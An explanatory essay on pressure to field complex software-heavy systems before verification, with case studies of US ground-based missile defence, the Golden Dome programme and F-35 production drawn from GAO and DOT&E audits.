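# Pressure to field complex software-heavy systems before their performance is verified

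## What fielding before verification means

By the end of September 2025, the US armed services had accepted 158 F-35 fighters in the newest configuration, none of which was fit for combat. The services had agreed to take them with truncated software, according to *F-35 Lightning II*, an assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E).

Fielding a system before verification means giving it to people who will rely on it before anyone has shown that it does what it should. Buyers and builders of complex, software-heavy systems often do this, usually without breaking any rules. US weapons programmes, for example, can begin fielding before they complete full operational testing (Defense One, 2025). Similar issues arise with government payroll systems, airliners and, more recently, AI models.

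### The terms

A requirement is a stated level of performance or safety that a system must reach. For example, a radar might have to detect an object of a given size at a given range. Verification means showing, by test or analysis, that the system meets its requirements. Fielding begins when people start to rely on the system. Fielding an AI model to users outside the company that built it is usually called release.

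The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes the developmental and operational testing of weapons. Developmental testing gives designers feedback while they are still working on the design, and contractors do part of it. In operational testing, government testers judge whether the system does its job in realistic conditions. A system that does well in developmental tests can do badly in operational ones. For example, a missile may hit its target in a scripted trial but miss when the crew is tired, the radar picture is cluttered and the target does something unscripted. A system can even meet every written requirement and still fail if the people who wrote the requirements misjudged the job.

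Three mechanisms account for much of the early fielding in the cases on record.

- **Concurrency** is overlap in time between development and testing on one side and production or use on the other. At the US Missile Defense Agency it often led to commitments to production and fielding before development was complete, as Chaplain (2020), in *Missile Defense*, testified for GAO.
- **Requirement relaxation** is lowering, deferring, waiving or redefining a requirement so that the system can go ahead. The truncated F-35 software is an example, since it disabled combat functions that older F-35s already had.
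- **Schedule pressure** is pressure to meet a date that someone set without regard to how long verification takes. A presidential directive of 2002, for instance, gave the Missile Defense Agency until 2004 to field a limited defence.

Schedule pressure tends to lead to the other two. Chaplain found that the agency had taken real steps to reduce concurrency but returned to it when development ran late or the schedule tightened. Schedule pressure does not always have this effect. For its SM-3 Block IB interceptor, the agency added tests and delayed the decision on full-rate production until it had completed them.

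### Committing money as knowledge arrives

GAO has argued against concurrency for decades. *Weapon Systems* (1990), a summary of GAO testimony, cites advanced weapons that went into production before passing critical tests and then did not perform as intended. It also argues that the Pentagon could wait until it knew more because the security environment had changed. This second argument is now weaker than the first, since Pentagon leaders justify faster fielding by pointing to rivals who field new technology quickly, and GAO itself treats slow delivery as a serious problem.

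The auditors' alternative is often called "fly before you buy". *Raising a Concurrency Concern*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Michael Sullivan, a GAO director, applied the phrase to the F-35 in testimony. *Dangerous Testing Plan for the F-15EX*, from the watchdog group POGO, defines it strictly to mean that combat-realistic operational tests come before production. That rule is hard to follow literally because the Pentagon has traditionally run initial operational tests on units from low-rate initial production, a small early batch. Testers therefore need a few production aircraft before they can find out whether the production model works. In practice, the dispute is over how many units to buy, and how firmly to commit to the rest, before those tests are finished.

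GAO's more detailed version requires specific knowledge before each large commitment of money. Under GAO's *Best Practices* (2004), the buyer starts development only after matching what it wants to the technology, engineering knowledge, time and funding it has. About midway through, the design must be stable and demonstrably able to meet its performance requirements. *Best Practices* places this check at the critical design review, the meeting at which a programme settles its detailed design. Before production begins, the developer must show that the product is reliable and that its factory can make it within cost, schedule and quality targets. If the knowledge at any of these points does not support the original case for the programme, the programme does not go forward. The rule works only if someone has the authority and the will to stop a programme that many people want.

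The advice has shifted somewhat in recent years. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that delivering a capability takes over 12 years on average, and it recommends iterative development. A team starts with mature technology, builds a "minimum viable product" (the smallest set of functions users would find worth having), fields it, and improves it in cycles. Requirements evolve with what the team has demonstrated instead of being fixed at the start.

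Iterative development can look like relaxing requirements, and sometimes it may be. The difference is the order of events. In iterative development, the team decides what the next version will do based on performance already demonstrated, and users know what they are getting. Requirements are relaxed when a system fails to meet one that its users were counting on and the programme then rewrites it to keep the date. Many programmes also neglect the advice to start with mature technology. Of the 40 that entered the Pentagon's pathway for rapid prototyping and fielding between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies.

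### Why software is hard to verify

An engineer who tests a steel beam under ten tonnes and then twenty can be fairly confident about how it will behave under fifteen. Software tests do not justify the same confidence, because software's behaviour is discontinuous. A small change in an input can send a program down a branch of code that no test has exercised, and the result may bear no relation to the results for nearby inputs. Software also does not wear out. Butler and Finelli, both engineers at NASA, point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that its faults are present from the beginning and appear only when an input from the outside world triggers them. This is why the two engineers could sensibly treat failures of a deterministic program as random events.

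Interactions make testing even harder. Thirty on/off settings allow more than a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second. Real programs have many more settings, and the order of events also matters. Testers therefore try only a sample, and they have to guess which combinations matter.

Late changes then make earlier test results less reliable. A correction in one module can break another that passed its tests months before, so a careful team reruns the old tests after each change. This is called regression testing, and because it takes time, it is an obvious step to cut when a deadline is close. In fiscal year 2025, the F-35's operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports against a single software version. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing.

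Integration problems also tend to appear last, because the whole system is assembled last. Separate teams build the sensors, displays and control software, and each part may pass its own tests against a simulated version of the others. By the time the parts run together, the programme has spent most of its time and money, and a serious problem is least welcome. Programme offices often blame testing for the delays that follow. GAO instead blames plans that were unrealistic from the start, including their assumptions about how well the system would do in tests. It compares testing to the "canary in the coal mine" because the tests revealed that the plans were unrealistic.

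### What failure-free testing can show

Even without a deadline, the length of testing limits how low a failure rate a programme can demonstrate. Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After n hours without a failure, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every rate for which that chance is below 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

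| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one unit | Time with 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 3,400 years |

The bottom rows are realistic. Butler and Finelli note that designers of life-critical systems have usually aimed for a probability of failure between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion over a mission of one to ten hours. They also use another method to calculate how long a tester would wait, on average, to see one failure in a system that fails once in 10 billion hours. The wait is similarly impractical, at about 1.14 million years with one unit on test and 114 years with 10,000 units.

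Butler and Finelli also consider the obvious workarounds, such as extrapolating from a program's improvement as programmers remove bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first correction and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth, and the failure rates followed a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Extended to the reliability that a flight-critical system needs, the line implies 23 corrections. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program at normal speed.

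Another way to avoid such long tests is to have several versions of the program written separately and choose the output by majority vote, on the assumption that the versions will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 versions and a million input cases, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Showing that a particular set of versions does fail independently takes as long as testing one ultra-reliable program. Speeding up the tests helps when the system handles inputs rarely. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years shrink to about 16 months. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that rate saves no time.

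Others in the field broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability that can be scientifically justified are "relatively modest". In a 1993 paper cited in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted the limit for software that needs ultra-high dependability. The same source notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way. In a Bayesian calculation, someone who starts out treating all failure rates as equally likely and then observes n hours without failure should give only an even chance to the next n hours being free of failure too.

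### How much evidence is enough

No complex system is ever fully verified. A programme is therefore not negligent merely because it fields a system with gaps in its evidence, and critics cannot reasonably demand proof that nobody could supply.

Disproving a very low failure rate takes far less testing than proving one. A system that fails on average once in a billion hours has about a one in a million chance of failing in its first thousand, so a single failure in a short trial is very strong evidence against a claim of that rate. Many systems also do not need to be nearly that reliable. Where a failure is an annoyance that a user can notice and correct, a few thousand hours without failure may be enough, and a hundred units can accumulate them in days. The difficulty of proving very low failure rates does not justify skipping tests on such systems.

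The 3/n rule also favors the system under test, because it assumes that test conditions match those of real use and that the software stays the same. An enemy who looks for weak points breaks the first assumption. Every update breaks the second, so strictly speaking the count of failure-free hours restarts from zero unless the developers can show that the earlier results still hold.

Butler and Finelli saw only two options for life-critical software, and liked neither. Designers could lower the reliability requirement to a level that tests can verify, or they could stop trying to measure reliability by experiment and rely on other grounds, such as the quality of the design method. Either way, someone has to judge how much evidence is enough for the intended use. That judgment should depend on how bad a failure would be, how many people would be exposed to it, and whether they have a backup.

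### Early production, early use and claims of proof

Arguments about early fielding often conflate practices with quite different risks. A buyer who orders production units before testing ends mainly risks money. If the tests find a fault, the buyer pays to retrofit the units already delivered, possibly several times. But the fault can't harm anyone until someone relies on those units.

Using a system early with known limits still exposes people to its failures, but they have a fair idea of where to expect trouble. They can keep the old system running beside the new one, or keep the new one off tasks it cannot yet do. The F-35s with truncated software are an example, since the services knew that the aircraft lacked combat functions. GAO has recommended a similar approach, in which the customer at first goes without the ultimate capability but gets a useful product sooner and at lower cost.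 This approach still depends on testing, because someone has to find the limits before anyone can warn users about them.

Fielding a system early is much worse when the programme describes its performance as proven. Users then have no reason to keep a fallback, so they retire the old system, drop the manual check, or make plans that only work if the new system does. The hardware and code may be the same as in the cautious case, but a minister's speech or a sales brochure can easily omit the caveats in a test report. Chaplain reports that, in the US missile defences for Europe, technical problems led the agency to deliver less capability than planned, and cuts in testing reduced confidence in the capability it did deliver. Calling those defences proven would have gone beyond the test results, even if they later turned out to work.

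## Missile defence deployed to a presidential deadline

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD) protects the United States against a small intercontinental missile attack, such as North Korea might attempt. The Pentagon fielded the first interceptors in 2004 to meet President George W. Bush's deadline. By 2020 the Pentagon had spent about $53 billion on the system, according to GAO, and its test office still could not say how well the system worked.

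An interception begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot plume of a launch. Radars on land and at sea then track the objects that the missile releases, and some are designed to distinguish the warhead from spent rocket motors, decoys and debris. Once the trajectory is clear enough, an interceptor leaves its silo in Alaska or California, flies towards a predicted meeting point and releases a "kill vehicle". This vehicle finds the warhead with its own sensors and steers into it, relying on the force of the collision because it carries no explosive charge. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) puts the closing speed at about 10 kilometres per second.

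Much of this depends on software, and on equipment thousands of kilometres apart working as one system. Each step relies on data from the one before, so an error in a radar track becomes an error in the interceptor's aim. Good results from the separate parts therefore don't show that the whole system works. In one test a Navy ship with the Aegis radar tracked a real target, and in another it passed tracking data to GMD's fire-control computers. The Aegis programme office thought these tests were enough. Officials at DOT&E wanted a ship to do both jobs together in real time, because combining them might introduce errors that neither test would reveal. The Missile Defense Agency cancelled the flight test in which a ship would have done this.

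### From test bed to deployment in two years

The agency first intended to build a test bed, where it could refine the design before anyone relied on it. Its plan had eight stages. Engineers would assess the critical technology, design the system and demonstrate the design in tests. The agency would wait until the end of the fifth stage to decide whether the system was ready for a military service to produce and operate.

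When Bush's 2002 directive arrived, GMD was at the third stage, where a pilot production line had just made its first components. From that point on, the plan allowed the agency to field a system early by carrying out all the remaining stages at once. The agency did so, and over the next two years it simultaneously matured GMD's technology, designed the system, tested the design, and produced and fielded interceptors.

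Test results gave little support for this. In December 2002 a kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster because flight vibration broke a pin in a circuit. Engineers had earlier steadied the circuit board with foam, but removed the foam to make the unit easier to produce and more reliable. In February 2004, about seven months before the planned fielding date, GAO reported that no component of the system had flown in its deployed configuration. The Missile Defense Agency did not plan to test a critical radar, Cobra Dane, in flight before that date, or to demonstrate the system as a whole. It had also put off work at a ground facility that would have tested the interceptor in realistic conditions, in order to spend the money on other things.

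The agency met the deadline. In the following fiscal year it tried two flight tests with the new interceptor, and both times the interceptor failed to leave its silo. In the second test, two of the three arms that hold the interceptor upright did not retract fully. One part had corroded, and some others were an older design that needed more force to crush. Quality officials at the agency told GAO that simple checks would have caught both faults.

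### Goals in place of requirements

In early 2002 the Pentagon in effect deferred two of its usual rules for missile defence until the agency was ready to hand a system over to one of the services. A weapons programme of this size would ordinarily have had firm performance requirements, written with the military commands that would use it, and would have needed approval from a senior official outside the programme to change its cost, schedule or performance.

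The agency instead set goals based on a range of possible threats and on what US industry could realistically build. It could revise these goals when time or money ran short. Its director decided, without fixed criteria, which changes were significant enough to report to Congress.

In February 2003 the agency told Congress that it would field up to 20 interceptors by the end of 2005. It lowered the figure to 18, then to 14, and finally had 10. Even so, the expected cost of this first block of work rose from $6.7 billion to about $7.7 billion, not counting work that the agency had pushed into the next block. The hurry was not the only cause, since an explosion at a supplier's plant also cut off one source of booster motors.

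The agency lowered the goals it could measure but left its performance goals unchanged, including a classified figure for the probability of a successful engagement. It could not check whether it had met the performance goals, because it estimated performance with computer simulations and lacked the flight data to show that the simulations matched reality.

The Pentagon objected when GAO judged the results against the 2003 goals instead of a revised baseline from 2005. GAO replied that goals stop being valid if an organisation keeps changing them to match what it has achieved. This seems right to me as an auditing principle, though it does not settle whether the original number of interceptors was sensible.

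### Retrofits and repeated tests

GMD officials admitted to GAO that they had paid too little attention to known weaknesses in quality control while speeding up the schedule. When the agency audited the kill vehicle's contractors in 2005, it found that they had not passed complete requirements down to their suppliers and could not build a consistent product. Nobody could determine how reliable the design was. The contract offered little financial incentive for quality. For the year to September 2005, only $9 million of a possible $407 million award fee depended on good quality assurance and supplier management, and the contractor earned $2.1 million of that. Programme officials recommended removing the first nine interceptors from their silos to replace suspect parts.

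In 2004, before the agency had shown that the first kill vehicle worked, it also committed to producing an improved version, the CE-II, while still developing it. It delivered 12 CE-II interceptors, although both CE-II flight tests failed. The second failure exposed a design flaw, and the agency halted deliveries in 2011. According to a 2012 GAO report, excerpted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the cost of the flight tests needed to confirm that the CE-II worked rose from $236 million to about $1 billion. GAO also reported that commanders had expected the interceptor to be ready in fiscal year 2009, but would now wait until at least 2013 for the information they needed to decide whether to rely on it.

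GAO reported in July 2020 that retrofitting the CE-II interceptors cost another $186 million. The extra testing cost about four times as much. Some of that testing cost would have arisen without concurrency, since a programme that tested first would also have had to find the flaw, fix it and fly again. The retrofit and the break in production are easier to attribute to building interceptors before the tests.

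Early fielding also used up interceptors that testers needed for flight tests. GMD averaged less than one flight test a year, against early plans for as many as four. In a real attack, crews would fire several interceptors at each incoming missile, but the agency did not test this in flight until March 2019, more than 14 years after it fielded the system. In that test, the first interceptor destroyed the target and the second struck one of the remaining objects, as its designers intended. In 2020 testers still wanted to see an interception at night and a defence against several missiles at once.

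### What the intercept record can show

GMD hit its target in five of eight intercept tests between 2007 and 2019. This count leaves out earlier flights, which did not use interceptors in their operational configuration. The last column of the table gives exact 95% confidence intervals, calculated from GAO's figures.

| Kill vehicle | Intercept tests | Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
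|---|---|---|---|
| CE-I | 3 | 2 | 9% to 99% |
| CE-II | 3 | 1 | 1% to 91% |
| CE-II Block I | 2 | 2 | 16% to 100% |
| All versions | 8 | 5 | 24% to 91% |

The Missile Defense Agency announced another successful intercept in December 2023. This brings the record to six out of nine and changes the combined interval only slightly, to between 30% and 93%.

The true uncertainty is probably larger than even these wide intervals show. The agency changed the interceptor between tests, so the combined figure probably understates how well the newest version works. Because the agency also chose the test conditions, the figure probably overstates how well the interceptor would work in combat.

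Simulations could in principle supply the missing evidence, but only if enough flight and ground tests confirm them. According to GAO, DOT&E reported for over a decade that it could not quantitatively evaluate GMD's effectiveness because of shortfalls in both kinds of testing.

### The case for a limited defence

The case for early deployment does not depend on GMD having been reliable in 2004. Before GMD, the United States had no system in place to stop even one intercontinental missile. An interceptor with a modest chance of hitting a nuclear warhead headed for a city is worth having, and the country's enemies decide when it will be needed. An unproven defence may also deter an attack, since the attacker does not know how well it works either.

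Firing several interceptors at each warhead helps too. If each interceptor has a 24% chance of success, the bottom of the range for the eight tests, and they succeed or fail independently, four have a 67% chance of stopping the warhead. At the top of the range, the chance is above 99.9%. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because the CE-II interceptors all shared a design flaw.

The system also improved. By 2020 the Pentagon had 44 interceptors in place, and GMD had succeeded in its last three intercept tests. GAO credits the agency with making the system more reliable and demonstrating more of its performance. Early in 2016 Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that DOT&E believed GMD could defend the country against a limited North Korean or Iranian attack. The same month, GAO concluded that flight tests were insufficient to demonstrate a useful defence. DOT&E could hold this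 view and still refuse to give a number, because a system can be able to intercept a missile without anyone knowing how often it would succeed.

This is a reasonable case for having some defence, but a weaker one for the 2004 date. The alternative in 2002 was to finish the test bed and then decide, which might have produced better interceptors a few years later. North Korea did not fly an intercontinental missile until 2017, so there was time for more testing, although Bush could not have known that. The same urgency also seems a poor justification for building 12 CE-II interceptors before one had passed a test, because the agency already had an earlier version in its silos.

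### The Redesigned Kill Vehicle

In 2015 the agency began work on a replacement, the Redesigned Kill Vehicle. To save money, it used commercial parts and reused components from the SM-3 Block IIA interceptor because it thought they were mature.

Specialists at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory warned the SM-3 contractor about performance risks in 2010. The agency's engineers repeatedly tried to enforce requirements that would have forced a redesign. In June 2015 the agency waived those requirements on the grounds that changing the design so late would cost too much and take too long. The problem carried over to the new kill vehicle. Its programme office rated the risks as highly likely, with major consequences, but noted that it could change the design later or seek waivers.

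The Pentagon's cost-assessment office recommended developing alternative designs for some components until the main design was proven. The agency declined because this would probably delay the first deliveries. In 2017 it adopted a plan to speed up the programme. A member of a review panel warned that the schedule left too little time to recover if the fixes failed, but the programme office concluded that its fixes would almost eliminate the risks.

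By October 2018, component tests indicated otherwise, and the agency postponed the critical design review. In its 2019 recovery plan, the agency finally put controlling technical risk ahead of meeting the 2023 fielding date. But the estimated cost of development and initial production had already risen from $0.87 billion to $2.91 billion. The review panel member who had given the warning, by then the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, stopped work in May 2019 and ended the programme in August, after the agency had spent $1.21 billion. The agency told GAO that it had actively managed the risks until it was clear that the contractor could not overcome them.

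The cancellation was expensive, but much less expensive than filling silos with kill vehicles that did not work. It came late, nine years after the first warning, and depended on a senior official who was willing to act on what he knew.

For the replacement, the Next Generation Interceptor, the agency first proposed to start production after a single flight without an intercept. After talking to DOT&E staff, it agreed to require two successful intercepts. In June 2024 GAO found that the programme planned to overlap design and production, while Congress was still pushing for a date earlier than 2028, according to Defense News' *Next gen homeland defense interceptor plans are risky watchdog says* (2024). The agency has since revised its plans because of problems with the rocket motor. Its director, Lieutenant General Heath Collins, told senators in April 2026 that he now expected the first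 flight test in 2029, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026).

### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump ordered a much larger system, Golden Dome, in January 2025. The order covers ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, from major powers as well as smaller states. Trump has said it will stop "very close to 100%" of incoming threats and be operating before his term ends, according to Axios' *The ups and downs of Trump's Golden Dome gambit*. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, told the April hearing that he aimed to deliver an operational capability by the summer of 2028.

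His public description of this has become more modest. In September 2026 he described a first stage, due by 2028, that would use mostly existing equipment to deter a limited attack by a rogue state or a "decapitation" strike on the country's leaders. A second stage, using technology that is not ready yet, would follow by 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028*. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be GMD with a few alterations, such as added Patriot and THAAD batteries, which shoot down missiles at shorter range. Guetlein has not disclosed the design.

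A smaller first stage built from existing systems is more realistic than the original promise and resembles the iterative development that GAO recommends. It would relax the requirement only if officials later presented it as the shield Trump described.

The cost estimates differ mainly because they are for different systems. Guetlein's figure is about $185 billion through 2035. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system that fully meets Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including more than $700 billion for interceptors in space. Guetlein has told Congress that he will not produce space interceptors unless they are affordable. He also says that the higher estimate does not reflect what he is building, but he and other supporters declined to detail their disagreements with it, according to Defense One's *Golden Dome defenders push back on $1.2T cost estimate*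 (2026).

The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, doubts the schedule. Its August 2026 report, as summarised by Legis1, suggests that producing interceptors, setting up units and choosing bases will each take several fiscal years. The Army has picked a battalion for Golden Dome but has not identified the weapons the battalion will operate.

GAO's closest evidence concerns the satellites meant to track missiles for the system. Its *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the Space Development Agency had overestimated how ready some critical technology was, and that it kept awarding contracts for a new batch every two years regardless of how the earlier satellites performed. This is another case of concurrency, although engineers get regular chances to correct mistakes because each satellite needs replacing after about five years.

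Guetlein is more confident. He told senators that he had an approved design and a testing strategy for 2028, that the greatest challenge was organisational rather than technical, and that he could switch to another technology if one part fell behind. Some of the early work supports him. The programme's first large tests concentrated on command-and-control software and the links between sensors and weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). GMD's managers left those parts until late. The Pentagon has also dropped SpaceX and other companies from parts of the space-interceptor competition after they failed an early stage of development, according to a Bloomberg story relayed by Interfax-Ukraine.

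But outsiders have little to check the programme against. Early in 2026 lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had not given them performance metrics, a schedule or a final design, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants More Insight into Golden Dome Budget*. Guetlein says the design has since been approved, but most of it remains secret.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E, the office that would normally provide an independent judgment, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. Collins told Congress in a written statement that the Missile Defense Agency leads both integration and testing for Golden Dome. That is normal for developmental testing, but it leaves independent assessment to about 46 people at DOT&E. Golden Dome is far larger than GMD, which DOT&E could not evaluate quantitatively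 even with its full staff.

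## The F-35 and buying aircraft before testing is finished

The Missile Defense Agency built 12 interceptors of a new design before the design had passed a flight test. The F-35 programme similarly bought hundreds of fighter aircraft before testing was finished, and two decades of audits document the consequences.

The F-35, or Joint Strike Fighter, is a stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions. The Air Force's F-35A uses ordinary runways, the Marine Corps' F-35B can land vertically, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. Development began in October 2001. By 2006 the Pentagon planned to buy about 2,443 aircraft for the US services.

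GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) criticised the timing of these purchases. The Pentagon planned to start production in 2007, with less than 1% of flight tests complete. Only one of the 15 test aircraft would be flying by then, and it lacked many of the design changes engineers had since made to save weight. An F-35 with all its sensors and software working together would first fly in 2011, after the Pentagon had ordered 190 aircraft for about $26 billion. By the end of initial operational testing in 2013, the Pentagon would have bought 424 aircraft for over $49 billion.

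GAO recommended delaying production until flight tests had demonstrated the basic airframe of each version. It recommended that the Pentagon then buy only the aircraft it needed for operational testing until a fully equipped F-35 had been demonstrated in flight. The Pentagon partly agreed but kept its plan, saying it was already limiting production enough.

### Why the planners chose overlap

The services wanted the aircraft soon because they had bought most of their fighters in the 1970s and 1980s and expected to start replacing them around 2010. If the manufacturer had waited for the end of testing in 2013, the first production aircraft would have arrived years later.

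Starting production early also gives the factory time to expand. Under the 2006 plan, output would rise from five aircraft a year to 133, which required close to $1 billion of new tooling and six times as many production workers. Workers get faster with practice, and a larger output spreads the cost of the factory over more aircraft, so steady production should lower the cost of each one. A long gap between the last test aircraft and the first production aircraft would raise that cost, because skilled workers and suppliers would move on to other work.

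This reasoning is sound if testing finds only small faults, because correcting a few early aircraft may then cost less than leaving a factory idle. The planners therefore needed confidence in the design before the aircraft had flown much, and they expected to get that confidence from simulation and laboratory tests. The Pentagon intended to use modelling to evaluate how the aircraft would fly and to support its decisions to invest in production.

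There was already evidence against relying on simulation this way. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found that flight tests often uncover problems that simulations miss, even in areas engineers understand well. The software of the F-22, an earlier stealth fighter, had worked in the laboratory but developed serious problems in the aircraft.

Officials also said that they could not agree a fixed price for the first orders because developing, testing and building the aircraft all at once created too much uncertainty. The government would instead reimburse Lockheed's costs, and so carry most of the risk of overruns. The same uncertainty probably meant that the design was not ready to be built in quantity.

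GAO preferred the incremental approach used for the F-16. Its makers delivered a basic daytime fighter less than four years after development began, and the Air Force bought more than 2,200 F-16s over about 30 years as engineers improved the design. The Pentagon replied that the F-35 was also incremental, since its software would arrive in three blocks. GAO was unconvinced because all three blocks belonged to a single 12-year development effort and 95% of the aircraft would have the final one. The comparison is limited because stealth depends on an aircraft's shape, so engineers could not have added it to the F-35 later the way they added better radars to the F-16.

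### What the programme knew in 2012

Six years later, the programme had flown about a fifth of its planned developmental tests, mostly the easier ones. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012) reported that the software had grown from a planned 19 million lines of code to over 24 million. The programme had verified only 4% of the requirements for mission systems, which include the radar, electronic warfare equipment and other sensors the aircraft needs to be useful in combat.

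The early tests did not support the planners' faith in simulation. Structural loads measured in flight differed from engineers' predictions. In ground tests, the carrier version's tail hook failed to catch the cable that stops an aircraft on deck. The F-35B averaged about half an hour of flying between failures, against a planned 2.2 hours at that stage. In November 2011 a Pentagon review concluded that the programme was still finding problems at a rate typical of a much earlier stage of design.

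By then the government faced at least $373 million in costs to correct faults in the first 63 production aircraft, or about $6 million each. This was under 4% of what those aircraft cost to build, and less than the government's $672 million share of other overruns on the same contracts. But these figures don't capture the full cost of starting production early. They cover only the faults testers had found so far, with the hardest tests still to come, and they leave out indirect costs such as late deliveries and delays in training pilots.

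In 2002 the Pentagon planned to buy 1,591 aircraft by 2017. By 2012 it had cut that number to 365, but it would still spend $69 billion on aircraft by the time developmental flight tests ended. The table shows the plan as GAO set it out in 2012.

| Fiscal year | Total aircraft bought | Total spending | Developmental flight tests complete at start of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | $0.8 billion | under 1% |
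| 2009 | 28 | $7.1 billion | under 1% |
| 2011 | 90 | $21.3 billion | 5% |
| 2013 | 150 | $33.8 billion | 32% |
| 2015 | 223 | $47.9 billion | 72% |
| 2017 | 365 | $69.0 billion | about 100% |

The later testers find a fault, the more aircraft need correcting. A fault that costs $1 million per aircraft to correct would cost up to $90 million in total if found in 2011 and up to $223 million if found in 2015. Slower purchasing under the 2012 plan reduced this risk, since a fault found in 2017 could have affected more than four times as many aircraft under the 2002 plan.

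### How one crack spread

In a durability test, engineers subject an airframe on the ground to the stresses of many years of flying. During the F-35A's test, cracks appeared in the forward wing root rib, part of the structure where the wing joins the body. The F-35B had the same weakness. According to GAO, DOT&E considered this the most significant of the structural faults because the repair was complex and would keep aircraft out of service.

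All 63 aircraft in the first four production batches needed the repair, including those the services already had. An F-35A needed it after 574 flight hours and an F-35B after 750, although the specification calls for a life of 8,000 hours.

A fault like this also disrupts work on the aircraft still in the factory. Engineers revise the drawings, suppliers make new parts, and workers may have to finish one step at a station meant for another. Because the three versions share parts, a change to one can require changes to the others. In 2011 Lockheed delivered nine production aircraft instead of the 31 it had expected, each more than a year late. Design changes, parts shortages and poor quality all contributed.

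Negotiations over the next contract, for the fifth batch, stalled because Lockheed and the government disagreed about who should pay for retrofits. In December 2011, they reached an interim agreement to split the known costs equally. Changes that later testing showed were needed would raise the contract's target cost, but Lockheed would earn no profit on them. The Pentagon also bought fewer aircraft in that batch, partly to pay for overruns and repairs on the earlier ones.

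When an aircraft does not fully meet its specification, Lockheed asks the government to accept it with what the programme calls a major variance. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) found that 475 of 830 such variances were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. Programme officials attributed the variances largely to developing and producing the aircraft at the same time. They said most posed little risk, but could not give GAO data to support this.

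### Why each purchase made stopping harder

By 2012 the programme supported a large workforce and hundreds of suppliers, and eight partner countries had signed agreements to buy the aircraft. The services were planning bases and the retirement of older fighters around the F-35. Any programme builds up commitments like these, but buying aircraft before testing is finished makes stopping even harder. Those aircraft need further development before they are fully useful, so cancelling would waste much of their cost as well as the money spent on design. Pausing production would raise the price of the remaining aircraft. So each year, buying another batch could look cheaper than stopping, even to an official who thought the original plan was a mistake.

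The Pentagon rejected several chances to slow down before the costs became obvious. GAO advised it in 2001 to delay development until critical technologies were mature, and in 2007 to buy no more than 24 aircraft a year until tests had shown how the F-35 flew. Each time, officials replied that the risk was acceptable. In 2008 they cut testing resources to rebuild the programme's financial reserve. In 2009 they extended development by a year but planned to increase production faster.

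The Pentagon could still slow purchases, and in January 2011 the defence secretary put the F-35B on two years' "probation" because of its technical problems. This probation limited US purchases of that version to three aircraft in fiscal year 2011 and six in 2012, according to Sullivan's GAO testimony, *Joint Strike Fighter* (2012). But nobody defined what the F-35B had to achieve to end its probation. The defence secretary lifted it after one year, when three of the five specific problems had only temporary fixes.

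The Pentagon finished initial operational testing in September 2023 and approved full-rate production in March 2024. Judging by later delivery counts, Lockheed had by then delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft to the United States and other countries. The original development programme ended more than a decade late, with acquisition costs about $250 billion above the first estimate. GAO names concurrency as a major cause of the cost growth, along with starting work with too little knowledge of the technology. The F-35 case alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed, or whether concurrency predicts cost growth in other programmes.

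### Technology Refresh 3

The programme began overlapping development and production again while it was still finishing the original aircraft. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) is a $1.9 billion upgrade that replaces the F-35's main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Many later improvements, known together as Block 4, depend on it.

Lockheed began building aircraft with the new equipment in summer 2023, before it worked properly. The supplier of the main processor was delivering units late and with defects because the design was immature. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably and caused problems with the radar and displays.

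At first the government tried to enforce a requirement by refusing to accept the aircraft, but Lockheed kept building them. Deliveries stopped from July 2023 to July 2024, and Lockheed put up to 110 aircraft into storage, according to The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026). GAO later concluded that planning for high production rates before TR-3 was ready was one reason the services had to accept aircraft that could not be used in combat.

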